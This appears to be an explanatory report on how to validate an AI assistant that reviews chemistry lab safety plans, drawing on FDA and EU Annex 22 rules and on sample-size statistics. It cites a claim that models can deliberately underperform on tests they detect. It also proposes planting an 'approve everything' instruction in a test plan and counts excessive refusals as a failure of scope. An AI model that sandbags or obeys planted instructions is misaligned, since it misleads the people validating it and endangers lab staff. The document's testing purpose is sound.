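Most laboratory assistants would be easy to place. One that looks up a flash point provides information, one that reviews a plan directs action, and one that controls a heater takes action. When the work involves lithium aluminium hydride, the consequences of relying on a wrong answer are severe in all three cases. The plan-review assistant would therefore rank fairly high, even with a closing note telling chemists to consult the safety officer. If the assistant answers follow-up questions, the department should test those conversations too. A chemist might begin by asking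 why hydrides need a dry flask and end by asking whether wiping the flask with a tissue is enough.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid with ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, which considers the likelihood and severity of harm. Less oversight makes a wrong output more likely to cause harm, but the likelihood of harm also depends on how often the product errs. A heater controller that acts independently but errs once in a million runs may cause less harm than an adviser that errs once in ten. The grid is better for deciding how much evidence to ask for than for predicting how much harm a product will do.

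Covington points out that the FDA doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing classes of medical device. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (October 19, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. The Chamber worries that small differences in how a company describes its product could greatly change what the FDA requires, which would tempt companies to design around the boundaries. A department would have the same problem on a smaller scale if it required 50 test cases for "advice" and 500 for "review", because somebody would be tempted to classify the assistant as an adviser to avoid the extra testing.

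The Chamber also wants the grid to account for any qualified person who reviews an output before it has an effect. That is reasonable if the reviewer catches errors, but trials with physicians show that we can't assume this. A department should give credit for its two signatures only after measuring how many planted errors the signers catch.

### Examining the product as medicine examines physicians

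The FDA is considering an approach it calls competency-based evaluation, which is similar to how physicians are assessed. Physicians take exams, practice under supervision and are reassessed later, but they aren't tested on every case they might meet. Under the FDA's approach, a product would first go through benchmarking, meaning large-scale tests without patients, and then through "clinical confirmation" in more realistic conditions.

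According to the FDA's wording as Innolitics quotes it, a manufacturer would have to test the finished product as users will receive it, not the foundation model alone. This is consistent with the results from LabSafety Bench, where adding reference documents often lowered a model's score. An assistant's maker therefore can't substitute the model's test results for tests of the assistant itself.

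The FDA lists ten elements for benchmarking and would choose among them according to a product's use and risk. The table gives a laboratory counterpart for each. "None" in the last column means that LabSafety Bench, LABSHIELD, SafeSci, BEAKER, LabOPBench and SafeLab don't appear to measure the ability separately.

| FDA element | What a laboratory assistant should do | Laboratory test so far |
|---|---|---|
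| Recognizing danger and escalating | Refer an unexplained tenfold scale-up to the safety officer | Partial: LABSHIELD |
| Staying within scope | Decline a phosgene plan if validated only for flammable and water-reactive solids | None |
| Calibration, uncertainty and deferral | Admit that it can't tell whether two reagents are compatible | None |
| Knowledge and task fidelity | Know that the hydride reacts with water | LabSafety Bench, SafeSci |
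| Gathering and analyzing information | Ask for a missing quantity | None |
| Quantitative analysis | Notice that 5 grams has become 50 | None |
| Communication and comprehension | Put the fire risk above a reminder about gloves | None |
| Robustness and reproducibility | Give the same warnings when the plan says "LAH" | None |
| Performance across subgroups | Work equally well on plans by new students and experienced chemists | None |
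| Agentic conduct | Wait for approval before heating | Partial: SafeLab, LABSHIELD |

Seven of the ten elements have no laboratory test, and the best-covered element is knowledge, where models were already strongest. Some benchmarks come close to testing other elements. SafeSci counts refusals, for example, but a model that refuses to explain how to make a toxin may still review a plan outside its validated scope.

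A department could write small tests for most of the gaps. To test scope, it could submit ten plans with materials it hasn't validated, and include in one plan a sentence telling the assistant to approve everything. To test calibration, it could submit a plan with a reagent identified only by an invented supplier code, and check that the assistant asks what the reagent is. Innolitics reports that the FDA would also count excessive refusals as failures of scope and false confidence as a failure of safety.

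An assistant can escalate too few cases or too many, so validation needs to measure both how many of the cases that need a specialist it refers and how many of its referrals are necessary. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports the FDA's concern that sending too many people for care wastes resources and erodes trust over time. Suppose 10 of a department's 200 plans a year need a specialist. An assistant that refers all 200 catches all 10 but does nothing useful. One that refers 9 of the 10 and 19 of the others makes 28 referrals, about a third of them necessary. Whether that is better than catching all 10 with 80 referrals depends on how long the specialist spends on each plan and how bad the missed one could be.

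Subgroup results can reveal failures that an average hides. An assistant that catches the main hazard in 57 of 60 plans scores 95%. But if all three misses are among the ten plans by new students, it scores only 70% for that group, which is also the least likely to notice a missed hazard.

The Chamber objects to the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability. It would rather test specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognizing when to escalate. The objection has some merit. A student who passes a hard chemistry exam can usually read a label, because people tend to acquire these skills together. Language models' abilities are more uneven, so a good result on one task is weaker evidence about another. In practice the two approaches may differ little, since most of the FDA's ten elements are already close to tasks.

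### An AI model as the examiner

The FDA wants manufacturers to set their methods and acceptance criteria in advance, and to use adjudicators who are independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. Marking thousands of open-ended answers by hand would be expensive. Innolitics quotes the agency as applying the same independence requirement to language models used as adjudicators, and infers that the FDA would accept them.

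The consultancy has long promoted this method. In 2024 it proposed to the FDA that engineers and radiologists audit an AI judge and accept more than 95% of its verdicts. It also suggests marking 1,000 reports by hand to prepare a judge to mark the remaining 9,000.

Overall agreement with experts is a poor measure of a judge when critical errors are rare. If 100 of 10,000 answers contain a critical error, a judge that passes every answer will agree with the experts 99% of the time and find none of the errors. The experts should check the judge on a set with plenty of known critical errors, and report the share it finds separately from its false alarms. A judge that is independent of the assistant's developer is less likely to miss the same hazards as the assistant, but models from different companies can still miss the same ones.

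### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Benchmarks may miss problems that arise from users, workflow or the local patient population. The FDA therefore describes five ways to test a product in more realistic conditions, roughly in order of rigor and patients' exposure to it. The agency might not require a prospective study in every case.

*Retrospective evaluation* uses real inputs from the past, possibly with synthetic ones where data are scarce. For the department, the real inputs would be old work plans. These are easy to collect and may come with a record of what went wrong, but they describe the chemistry the department used to do.

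In *shadow deployment*, the product runs on current cases, but the people doing the work don't see its output. Each plan would go to the assistant and the usual reviewers at the same time. Afterwards, an expert would compare the assistant's list with the reviewers' comments and decide which differences mattered. This tests the assistant on the plans chemists actually write, with their abbreviations and missing pages, before anyone can follow its advice.

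In a laboratory, a strict version could leave the hidden list in a file until the end of the month even if it correctly warned of an explosion that both reviewers had missed. Somebody outside the review should read each list before the experiment starts and step in if it contains an urgent warning that the reviewers missed. The department would record the reviewers' original comments first to keep the comparison fair.

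Shadow deployment is good at finding common problems but can miss rare ones. At 200 plans a year, three months would give 50 plans. If the assistant makes a critical error in 2% of plans, there is a 36% chance that none will appear among the 50 (0.98⁵⁰), so a clean result wouldn't mean much. Shadow deployment also can't show how people respond to the advice, since they never see it. And it suits a single written list better than a dialogue, because nobody answers the hidden assistant's questions, such as how much hydride the chemist will use.

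The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the FDA for examples of when shadow evidence would be enough. In laboratories, it could reasonably be enough for an assistant that retrieves safety data, if the chemist can check the source. An assistant that reviews plans should still go through a trial with reviewers afterward.

*Standardized patient interactions* use trained actors, who could respond to the product's questions. To test a laboratory assistant, a colleague could play a chemist who is in a hurry, gives the quantity only when asked, and insists that the reaction has always been safe. Using the same script for every version of the assistant would make the versions easier to compare.

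In *clinician adjudication*, experts judge the product's output on real cases, with or without knowing where it came from. Safety officers could grade lists written by the assistant and by colleagues, with the names removed. A *prospective study*, which may be a randomized trial, follows what happens when people use the product. It is the only one of the five that directly tests whether plans become safer in ordinary use.

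Lenz considers these methods reasonable and notes that other kinds of device have used them. The difficulty is deciding how many cases each one needs, and the FDA asks for advice on that. The agency also has to decide what counts as good enough when no single answer is correct. According to Innolitics, it suggests comparing a product either with the consensus of a qualified panel or with a median clinician. In a laboratory, if a panel finds ten hazards in a plan and a typical safety officer finds seven, an assistant that finds eight meets the second standard but not the first. The typical officer is a fair standard for an assistant that gives a second opinion, but not for one that replaces the only expert reader.

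### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

In the proposal with the largest potential effect, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before sale if the manufacturer monitors the product more closely afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the original benchmarks, having independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and looking for drift. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* adds that a manufacturer may need to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as its own product.

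Innolitics strongly supports the exchange. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one population, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted, and companies can pay for it out of sales. The consultancy stands to gain, since it sells this kind of work to manufacturers, but its argument about versions is sound, because after a provider changes its model, even an excellent earlier study may be less useful than a current check.

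Lenz is more doubtful that the FDA will do it. Earlier guidance on high-risk and novel devices already let companies use data collected after sale to resolve some remaining questions about effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the agency's device center has been reluctant to use that option. The FDA might also need new legal powers to impose new monitoring duties. MedTech Dive reported that in an earlier consultation the trade group AdvaMed opposed duplicative or prescriptive monitoring requirements and argued that existing quality rules already provide strong mechanisms. Industry may therefore like the first half of the exchange more than the added monitoring.

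Whether the exchange makes sense also depends on how many cases somebody can monitor. Suppose testing before use can't distinguish a critical error rate of 1% from one of 3%. A department with 200 plans a year would expect two errors at the lower rate and six at the higher one, so it might need years to tell which rate it has. A maker that serves 500 of these departments would see 100,000 plans a year. If experts checked one in 50, they would expect to find about 20 errors at the lower rate and about 60 at the higher one, an obvious difference. Pooled monitoring could work well, but a single department can't make up for weak testing by monitoring its own plans carefully.

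The severity of errors also matters. If an assistant leaves out a reminder about labels, the department can correct the fault after seeing it a few times, but it can't wait for a few hydride fires before correcting the fault that causes them. A sensible version of the exchange would allow uncertainty about usefulness, such as whether the lists are too long, but not about critical errors.

### Updates by the model's developer

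The FDA asks in question 24 how manufacturers should detect and respond to updates by third-party model developers. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible mechanisms. A manufacturer could also repeat the original benchmarks on the modified product, and a change plan is one way to get the modified product authorized in advance. Innolitics recommends negotiating pinned versions and notice of changes without waiting for guidance.

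This makes the manufacturer responsible for a change it may not know about. To help, the FDA suggests a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. A model's developer would give the agency confidential information, and manufacturers could refer to it in their submissions with the developer's permission. The file might cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in healthcare, results for subgroups, safeguards, audit logs and commitments to announce updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the file wouldn't authorize the model for any medical use, and that the manufacturer would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective.

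A master file could spare a developer from answering the same questions for fifty manufacturers, and it would let the FDA see details the developer won't publish. The benefit to manufacturers is less clear. If the contents stay confidential, a manufacturer could cite a file it has never read. A list of known failures would be more useful to the people writing the tests than to a reviewer who sees it afterwards. The FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose such information, and asks what would make a voluntary file worthwhile.

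Laboratories have no equivalent agency to keep a file, but the FDA's list is a good set of questions for a purchasing department to ask vendors. A group of universities might get answers that a single customer wouldn't. The commitment to announce updates is the most important item to insist on.

The consultation drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. They came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Provider groups say the technology companies that make generative AI devices should be responsible for their safety and performance because those companies are best equipped to evaluate them, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, October 22, 2026).

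That is right about the model but only partly right about its use. The maker of a laboratory assistant can run thousands of test cases and compare versions, which few departments have the resources to do. But the maker doesn't know that one research group has no working glovebox, or that the safety officer reads plans between meetings. A department can fairly demand the maker's test results, but it still has to test how its own people use the product.

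### From a requirement to a pass mark

Lenz raises the most basic objection to the discussion paper, which is that the FDA asks for acceptance criteria fixed in advance but doesn't discuss how to write requirements for a product whose outputs vary. In device development, acceptance criteria should come from those requirements, which are called design inputs. Lenz thinks the question of how to write them should arguably come before the discussion of risk and testing.

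For ordinary software, it is easy to get from a requirement to a pass mark. In UpDoc's change plan, for example, an imported glucose reading must match the value a patient would have entered by hand, so the pass mark is zero mismatches. A requirement such as "responds helpfully to a worried patient" doesn't lead to any particular number, so a manufacturer might pick a benchmark because it is available and choose a pass mark that its product can reach.

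Lenz also observes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation under new names. The old terms are better here because verification means checking against a specified requirement, so anyone who uses the word has to say what the requirement is, whereas a company can report a benchmark score without ever setting a requirement.

A department can start from the accident it wants to prevent. Water on a hydride fire could badly burn someone, so the department might require that the assistant never recommend water for a plan with a water-reactive material, and that it name a suitable extinguisher if the plan doesn't. The test plans would give the reagent's full name, an abbreviation or a trade name, and the department would submit each plan several times. The pass mark could be no recommendation of water in any run, and a suitable extinguisher in at least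 95% of them. The 95% is still a judgment, but the safety officer can defend it using the reviewers' measured catch rate for a missing extinguisher. If reviewers catch nine in ten such omissions without the assistant, and still do when the assistant's list leaves the extinguisher out, one in 200 of the plans that don't name a suitable extinguisher would go ahead without one.

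## Draft Annex 22: the European proposal on AI in drug manufacturing

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the set of rules drug makers follow so that every batch of medicine is safe and of the right quality. It covers buildings, staff, equipment, records and computers, and government inspectors check that factories comply.

In July 2025, the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of medicines inspectorates, proposed an annex on AI in drug manufacturing. PIC/S's six-page draft, *Annex 22*, is much firmer than the FDA's discussion paper and states that language models "should not be used" in critical applications. Its evidence rules are the most detailed of any text discussed here, and most of them would be useful even without the ban.

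### Which uses count as critical

For critical applications, which have a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft covers only static, deterministic models. A static model's parameters are frozen during use, so it doesn't learn from new data. A deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input. Software that sorts photographs of vials into "accept" and "reject" can meet both conditions.

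A factory may use a language model for non-critical work if a suitably qualified and trained person is responsible for ensuring that its outputs suit the intended use. US inspectors already hold companies to a similar standard. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) describes an FDA warning letter from April 2026 to a drug maker that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit.

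GMP protects patients, not factory workers, so even in a drug factory, an assistant that only checked plans for dangers to staff would probably count as non-critical. A chemistry department that borrows the draft therefore has to replace "patient safety" with "staff safety" and decide whether the assistant's impact is "direct". The draft doesn't define "direct", as ISPE (2025), an association of pharmaceutical engineers, complained in its response. Two people read every plan before work begins, so someone could argue that the impact is indirect.

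The drafters have considered a better test, which would focus on errors with a high impact and a low chance of detection. McGhee (2026) reports this in *Innovation and Regulation*, summarizing a December 2025 talk by Ib Alstrup, the Danish inspector who leads the drafting group. By that standard, plan review is critical because a missing disposal step is dangerous and hard to notice, while looking up a flash point is not critical if the worker can check the safety data sheet.

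### Describing the inputs

Clause 3.1 requires a detailed description of the model's task and the data it will receive, including all common and rare variations. An expert in the process is responsible for the description, and the factory approves it before acceptance testing. Clause 3.2 calls for dividing the inputs into subgroups where applicable, for example by site, equipment or defect type.

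*What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a consultant's case in which a drug maker used an AI tool to rate the risk of deviations, which are departures from normal procedure. The quality team approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. When the consultant compared several months of ratings, he or she found that the tool had rated every deviation from one site medium or low. The tool had learned from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging, and the tool gave lower ratings when it didn't find familiar words such as "sterile". The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it wasn't trained on.

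An assistant that accepts any text a chemist uploads can't fully comply with clause 3.1, because nobody can list all the ways to write a plan. It could come close if chemists instead filled in a form, choosing materials from an approved list, quantities within set ranges and operations from a set of options. Plans that didn't fit the form would go to the safety officer. Adding a free-text box for the procedure would bring back some of the problem, but the department would still know which materials and scales it had tested.

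### At least as good as the process it replaces

The process expert also defines the acceptance criteria, which can differ between subgroups, and the factory must approve them before testing starts. This rule governs the people who run the test, so a test of a language-model assistant can meet it as easily as a test of any other product.

Clause 4.3, headed "No decrease", is harder to meet. The criteria should be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces, so the factory has to know how well that process performs. According to Drapeau, most organizations have never measured this.

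Suppose a department gives its reviewers 60 old plans, each with one serious omission, and they catch 48 of the omissions, or 80%. An assistant that replaced a reviewer would then have to catch at least 80%. But with only 60 plans, the 95% interval for the reviewers' true rate is about 68% to 88%. An assistant that caught 49 of the same 60 would pass, although it might well be worse than the people it replaced. The draft doesn't specify how precisely a factory must measure its baseline.

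The plan-review assistant doesn't replace anybody, so the rule would apply to the whole review, and reviewers with the assistant would have to catch at least as many serious omissions as reviewers alone. A comparison isn't always possible because, as ISPE points out, AI may change the process too much. This could happen if the assistant commented while the chemist was still writing, so that no unassisted plan ever existed.

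The rule also sets a low standard where the existing process is poor. If reviewers miss half of all serious omissions, an assistant that misses half would pass.

### Test data the model has never seen

Test data must represent the full range of the intended use and include every subgroup, with enough cases in each for "adequate statistical confidence". If an assistant catches about 90% of omissions, measuring that rate to within ten percentage points takes about 35 plans per subgroup. Four classes of material and three scales of work make 12 combinations, which would need 420 plans, or more than two years' supply for a department that reviews 200 a year. Testing each class and each scale, but not every combination, would take about 140 plans, but the department would then know less about unusual combinations, such as a water-reactive solid at the largest scale.

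Clause 5.6 advises against generated test data and requires a full justification for any use of it, so using a language model to write the missing plans would need to be justified. The clause gives generative AI only as an example, so an old plan from which a colleague has deleted a step might also need a justification. That justification would be easy to write, since the colleague knows exactly which step is missing.

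The draft is strictest about the independence of test data, which nobody may use to develop the model. The factory must control access to the data, log who opens them, keep no copies elsewhere, and record how often it uses them. Alstrup (2021), in *Questions to critical GxP AI/ML applications*, asked companies for evidence of this independence four years before the draft. The questions concerned static models trained on labeled examples, which may explain why Annex 22 fits vial sorters much better than chatbots.

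The draft allows users to show that test data is independent by collecting it after training has finished. If a department uses a pinned model version, plans that its chemists wrote after the version's release can't have been in the training data. Drapeau argues that users of a language model can't prove independence because they can't inspect its training data. That is true for published benchmarks and for old plans that have been on a public website.

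Collecting 60 new plans would take almost four months at 200 a year, so the department couldn't wait for a retirement notice before starting. It should also check that its contract stops the provider from training on uploaded plans, because next year's model could otherwise be trained on this year's test.

Drapeau also points out that new plans can still closely resemble published ones. A hydride reaction in tetrahydrofuran, for example, is a textbook procedure, and the model has probably read many versions of it. Most of the department's future plans will resemble textbook procedures too, so the result would be misleading only if the test plans were more ordinary than the real ones.

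Staff who have seen the test data shouldn't help develop the model. If an organization is too small to keep these roles separate, clause 6.5 allows someone who has seen the data to work on the model only alongside a colleague who hasn't. For example, in a department with one safety officer, that officer could adjust the assistant's instructions with a chemist who has never opened the test plans.

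### Explanations and confidence scores

For critical applications, clause 8 requires a record of which features of the test data contributed to each decision, and a review of whether those features were sensible. For example, a heat map might show that a vial sorter rejects cracked vials because of a lamp reflection rather than the crack.

A language model's explanation of its decision is only more output from the same model, and Drapeau warns that it may be plausible without describing the computation that produced the decision. A department can get better evidence by changing the plan it gives the assistant. Replacing tetrahydrofuran with a non-flammable solvent should remove the warning about solvent vapor, while changing only the chemist's name should change nothing important. LIME, one of the techniques the draft names, also works without access to a model's internals, by fitting a simpler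 model around a single prediction. Such tests would satisfy the clause only partly, because they can show what led to a warning but not why the assistant omitted one.

Under clause 9, a model should, where applicable, log a confidence score for each result, and the factory should consider marking a result "undecided" if the score is very low. For example, a vial sorter that gives a 51% probability of a crack could pass the vial to a person.

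Language models also calculate probabilities, but for the next piece of text, so a fluent false statement can score highly. A department could instead submit each plan to the assistant ten times. A warning on all ten lists would go to the chemist as usual, and one on only four would go to the safety officer as undecided. The department would have to use plans with known hazards to check whether more frequent warnings are more likely to be right. This method needs the randomness that the draft prohibits, because a deterministic model would return the same list ten times. It also can't detect a hazard that the assistant misses every time.

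### Deciding whether to retest

Change control under clause 10.1 covers the model, the system around it and the whole process it supports. The factory must document any change, evaluate whether to retest the model, and fully justify a decision not to retest. The packaging site shows why change control should cover the process, because the tool began giving wrong ratings when the company used it somewhere new.

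An assistant's maker can follow this rule for its own instructions and documents, but not for unannounced changes by the foundation model's provider. Drapeau calls a change-control trigger that nobody can observe "a hope". Clause 10.2 is therefore as important as this rule, because it requires effective measures to detect unauthorized changes. The daily check with fixed plans would be one such measure.

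The inputs can change as well, and clause 10.4 requires regular monitoring for this. A department could track the monthly share of plans that contain a material that wasn't in its test set. If that share rises from 2% to 15% because a new research group has arrived, the old tests no longer represent the department's work, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

Assessing a change is difficult even after someone has noticed it. According to Potter in *Innovating Regulation*, the Irish inspector Kevin O'Donnell said at a panel that updating AI is not a simple risk assessment exercise and that companies will probably have to revise their change management systems.

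Under clause 2.2, the factory must have the documentation available for review even if a supplier trained and tested the model. In the talk, Alstrup warned about relying on suppliers, describing a case in which inspectors of a clinical trial found that a large drug company had never validated a critical system because it had accepted its cloud vendor's assurances. The vendor then refused to deal with auditors, and the product's approval came four months late. A foundation model provider is even less likely to open its records to a chemistry department, so this may be the hardest clause for a purchased assistant to meet.

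### Would identical outputs make a language model safe?

The draft introduces its ban on language models with the words "Following the above", so the ban seems to rest on the requirements for static models and identical outputs. That reasoning combines two different problems, change over time and randomness, and leaves out open-ended input, which is probably the most serious problem for plan review.

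A language model's answers vary because software usually picks each token (a word or part of one) at random, using probabilities the model calculates. The software can instead choose the most probable token every time, but a hosted model's answers may still vary slightly, as they did when Chen and colleagues ran the same versions of GPT-3.5 twice.

Some of the remaining variation can come from rounding. On an ordinary computer, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A provider processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which its computers add numbers. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice. A laboratory that runs a downloadable model on its own computer can keep the software,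 the hardware and the grouping of requests constant, and so get the same text every time.

An assistant can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Suppose a repeatable assistant always omits the disposal step in the same 5 of 100 plans, while a variable assistant omits it at random in 5% of runs on any plan. Both miss the step 5% of the time, but only the repeatable one meets the draft's criterion. If the department runs the variable assistant twice on each plan and combines the lists, it will miss the step in only 0.25% of plans (0.05 × 0.05). Running the repeatable assistant twice will still miss it in 5%. Real errors are usually a mix of both kinds, so the gain would be smaller in practice.

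Identical inputs are also rare in plan review. An assistant that always warns about "lithium aluminium hydride" but never about "LAH" would meet the criterion, because the two names are different inputs.

Still, identical outputs have advantages. Testers need only one run per plan, investigators can reproduce an answer after an accident, and a single altered word in a daily check shows that something has changed.

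GMP already accepts variable performance from people. In *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output*, Klimas compares AI with the inspectors who look for defects in vials of sterile medicine. In Knapp tests, inspectors examine the same vials repeatedly to measure how often they reject each one, and an automated system has to do at least as well. For example, if people reject a certain vial in eight of ten inspections, a machine that rejects it in nine is acceptable even though it isn't perfectly consistent. Klimas proposes qualifying AI the same way, with difficult test cases and periodic retesting.

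The comparison is a good argument against requiring identical outputs, but a weaker one for allowing language models in general. A vial inspector has a narrow task, and different inspectors tend to make different mistakes. Klimas concedes that unexpected behavior in AI can be more abrupt and more systemic.

A pinned model version appears to meet the draft's definition of static, because its weights don't change during use. A memory feature that carried information from one chemist's conversation into the next could still make the assistant's behavior drift, but the department can ask for that feature to stay off. The draft would still exclude a pinned model that always gave the same output for the same input, because it explicitly names language models.

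The problem of open-ended input would remain. A conventional text classifier that rates plans as high or low risk could be static and deterministic, and so fall within the draft's scope, while processing the same untidy plans as the prohibited assistant. It could also fail in the same way as the tool at the packaging site. The ban makes some sense as a temporary default because inspectors can apply it easily and it excludes many products that would be hard to test. For a chemistry department, though, limiting and describing the inputs would improve safety more than requiring identical outputs.

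### The consultation and the workshop

The consultation closed on October 7, 2025. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) counted about 1,300 public comments on Annex 22. McGhee gives 5,600, which may include comments on related drafts or count separate points within each submission. ISPE asked regulators to allow generative AI and language models in critical applications when a company can justify the use based on risk. It also objected to dividing all uses into critical and non-critical, because risk is a matter of degree.

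According to McGhee, the drafters were considering in December 2025 whether to keep the ban, allow language models with human oversight, or allow them with technical guardrails. Alstrup doubted how well people could review large volumes of AI output, because they become less vigilant when the output is usually right. Trials with physicians support this concern.

The draft's rule on human oversight could make the second option stricter than it sounds. If a factory tests a model less because a person makes the decision, clause 3.3 requires the factory to describe that person's responsibility and monitor their training and consistent performance, as for any other manual process. Depending on the risk, the person may have to check every output. For a chemistry department, this would mean regularly repeating the test with planted errors.

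Drapeau would test the person and the system together, as drug makers do when they fill vials with a nutrient liquid instead of medicine to see whether microbes get in. Either a contaminated room or poor handling by staff is enough to fail that test. On this view, a safety officer qualifies to use one version of an assistant for one task, and a change to the officer, the version or the task means reassessing the qualification.

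By May 2026, the regulators were reconsidering the criterion of identical outputs. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's group of manufacturing inspectors, told Bioprocess Online (*What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, 2026) that the drafters would decide whether to consider a model's impact and ways to reduce the risk instead of whether the model is deterministic or probabilistic.

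EMA held a workshop on this question, with an open session on June 30 and a closed meeting of the drafting group on July 1. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the questions the agency sent to experts, including how guardrails can stay effective when the underlying model changes, what evidence would justify relying on them, and whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for generative AI regardless of the safeguards. Academics and regulators were also invited, but EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned all six topic presentations to speakers from industry and professional associations. The experts' case for guardrails may therefore have been stronger than their case against them.

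EMA expected the workshop to produce a report, but none appears to have been published yet. In February, EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on June 16, moved publication to early 2027. Drapeau reports that the inspectors' work plan still aimed to give the Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026, which fits the later date. On November 4, Annex 22 was still a consultation draft that included the ban.

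## The rules compared, and an evidence file for one assistant

Draft Annex 22 is unusual in banning language models from critical uses, but its rules on evidence resemble those for testing laboratories, medical laboratories and medical devices. All five sets of rules tie the evidence to a stated use and call for more after an important change. They differ in who must hold the evidence and what the product must match.

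| Rules | Object of validation | Who holds the evidence | Comparator | Trigger for new evidence | A supplier's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | The method, and the software with its interfaces | Laboratory | The customer's needs | A change that affects the original validation | Laboratory must authorize and validate it before use |
| CLIA and ISO 15189 | The test as the laboratory runs it | Manufacturer, then laboratory | The manufacturer's figures, or the laboratory's own | A modification; under CLIA also a new critical part or six months | Laboratory checks again after new reagents or parts |
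| FDA change plans | The whole device | Manufacturer, with FDA review | The original and the previous version | Every planned change; others may need a new submission | No specific rule for foundation models |
| FDA discussion paper | The finished product | Manufacturer, perhaps with a developer's confidential file | A panel's consensus or a median clinician | Changes to any component, and perhaps regular retests | An open question |
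| Draft Annex 22 | The model, on a described range of inputs | Factory, even if a supplier ran the tests | The process the model replaces | Any change, unless the factory justifies not retesting | Factory must detect unauthorized changes |

The choice of comparator can decide the result. Suppose a department's reviewers alone catch 80% of omissions, its current assistant catches 92%, and a new version catches 88%. The new version passes under Annex 22 because it does better than the reviewers. It fails under an FDA-style plan with a 3-point margin because it is 4 points worse than the current version. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the result depends on the need the department wrote down. It makes sense to compare with the reviewers when deciding whether to have an assistant at all, and with the previous version when deciding whether to accept an update.

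None of the rules deals well with the last column. A laboratory can't authorize a change that nobody has told it about. A change plan has to describe the change in advance, which Hall Render reports may be difficult to do fully for generative AI.

### Which assumptions fail for a hosted model

The rules work best when the laboratory knows which version of a tool it is using, can describe what goes into the tool, can test it on material it hasn't learned from, and hears about changes before they happen. A glucose analyzer usually meets all four conditions, but a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers, usually doesn't.

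Pinning a model version mostly satisfies the first condition, although the provider may still send some requests to another model. The second fails if chemists can upload any text, and a form with fixed materials and quantities only partly fixes this. The third fails for published benchmarks, but a department can meet it by testing with recent plans that it keeps private. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adds that models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect, so test plans should look like ordinary ones and be submitted through the page chemists normally use.

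The fourth condition is the hardest to repair. Providers announce retirements, but they don't promise to announce every change to their filters. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists "passive-model evolution" among the ways a product could change after sale, alongside deliberate modifications and developers' updates. Lenz points out that under the FDA's quality rules, design changes trigger verification after release. A generative product may drift without a design change. A department can ask for notice in its contract, but it also needs regular checks that don't depend on that notice.

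### How many clean cases limit an error rate

Suppose an assistant reviews *n* plans without a single critical error. Its true error rate may still be above zero, but the clean result limits how far above. If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* clean results is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

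If the true rate were higher than this limit, a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time. In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the formula for small trials of new treatments. They warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless because a few patients were not harmed.

| Clean cases | Upper limit on the error rate | Time to collect them at 200 plans a year |
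|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 8 weeks |
| 60 | 4.9% | 4 months |
| 299 | 1.0% | 18 months |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 15 years |

For larger numbers, dividing 3 by *n* gives nearly the same answer. Drug-safety researchers use this shortcut too. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, planned for 1,250 patients, the number considered feasible within two years. If none of them had liver problems, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000, with 95% confidence. But the researchers expected about 16 cases, so they added a comparison group. The formula is useful only for errors that a good assistant almost never makes, so the department needs a comparison with people for common omissions.

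*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, treats a claim about an error rate as supported only if the threshold was set before testing and the upper limit on the error rate is no higher than that threshold. A department that observes no errors in 60 cases can therefore claim a rate below 5% but not below 1%.

Even a good assistant may also fail to complete 299 cases without a critical error. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would pass only 74% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5% would pass 22% of the time. The department could instead use 473 cases and allow one critical error, which supports the same 1% limit. An assistant with a rate of 0.1% would then pass 92% of the time. The department has to choose this design before the test, because allowing an error after seeing it, or adding cases until the result looks acceptable, would invalidate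 the calculation. Somebody should also read the one allowed error, because the department may want to exclude that kind of plan.

Each new version must be tested again, so at the 1% level, six new versions a year need 6 × 299 = 1,794 clean cases. If an expert takes ten minutes to grade each list, grading will take 299 hours a year. Collecting fresh plans for all six tests would take nine years, but the department can reuse locked plans if nobody tunes the assistant to them.

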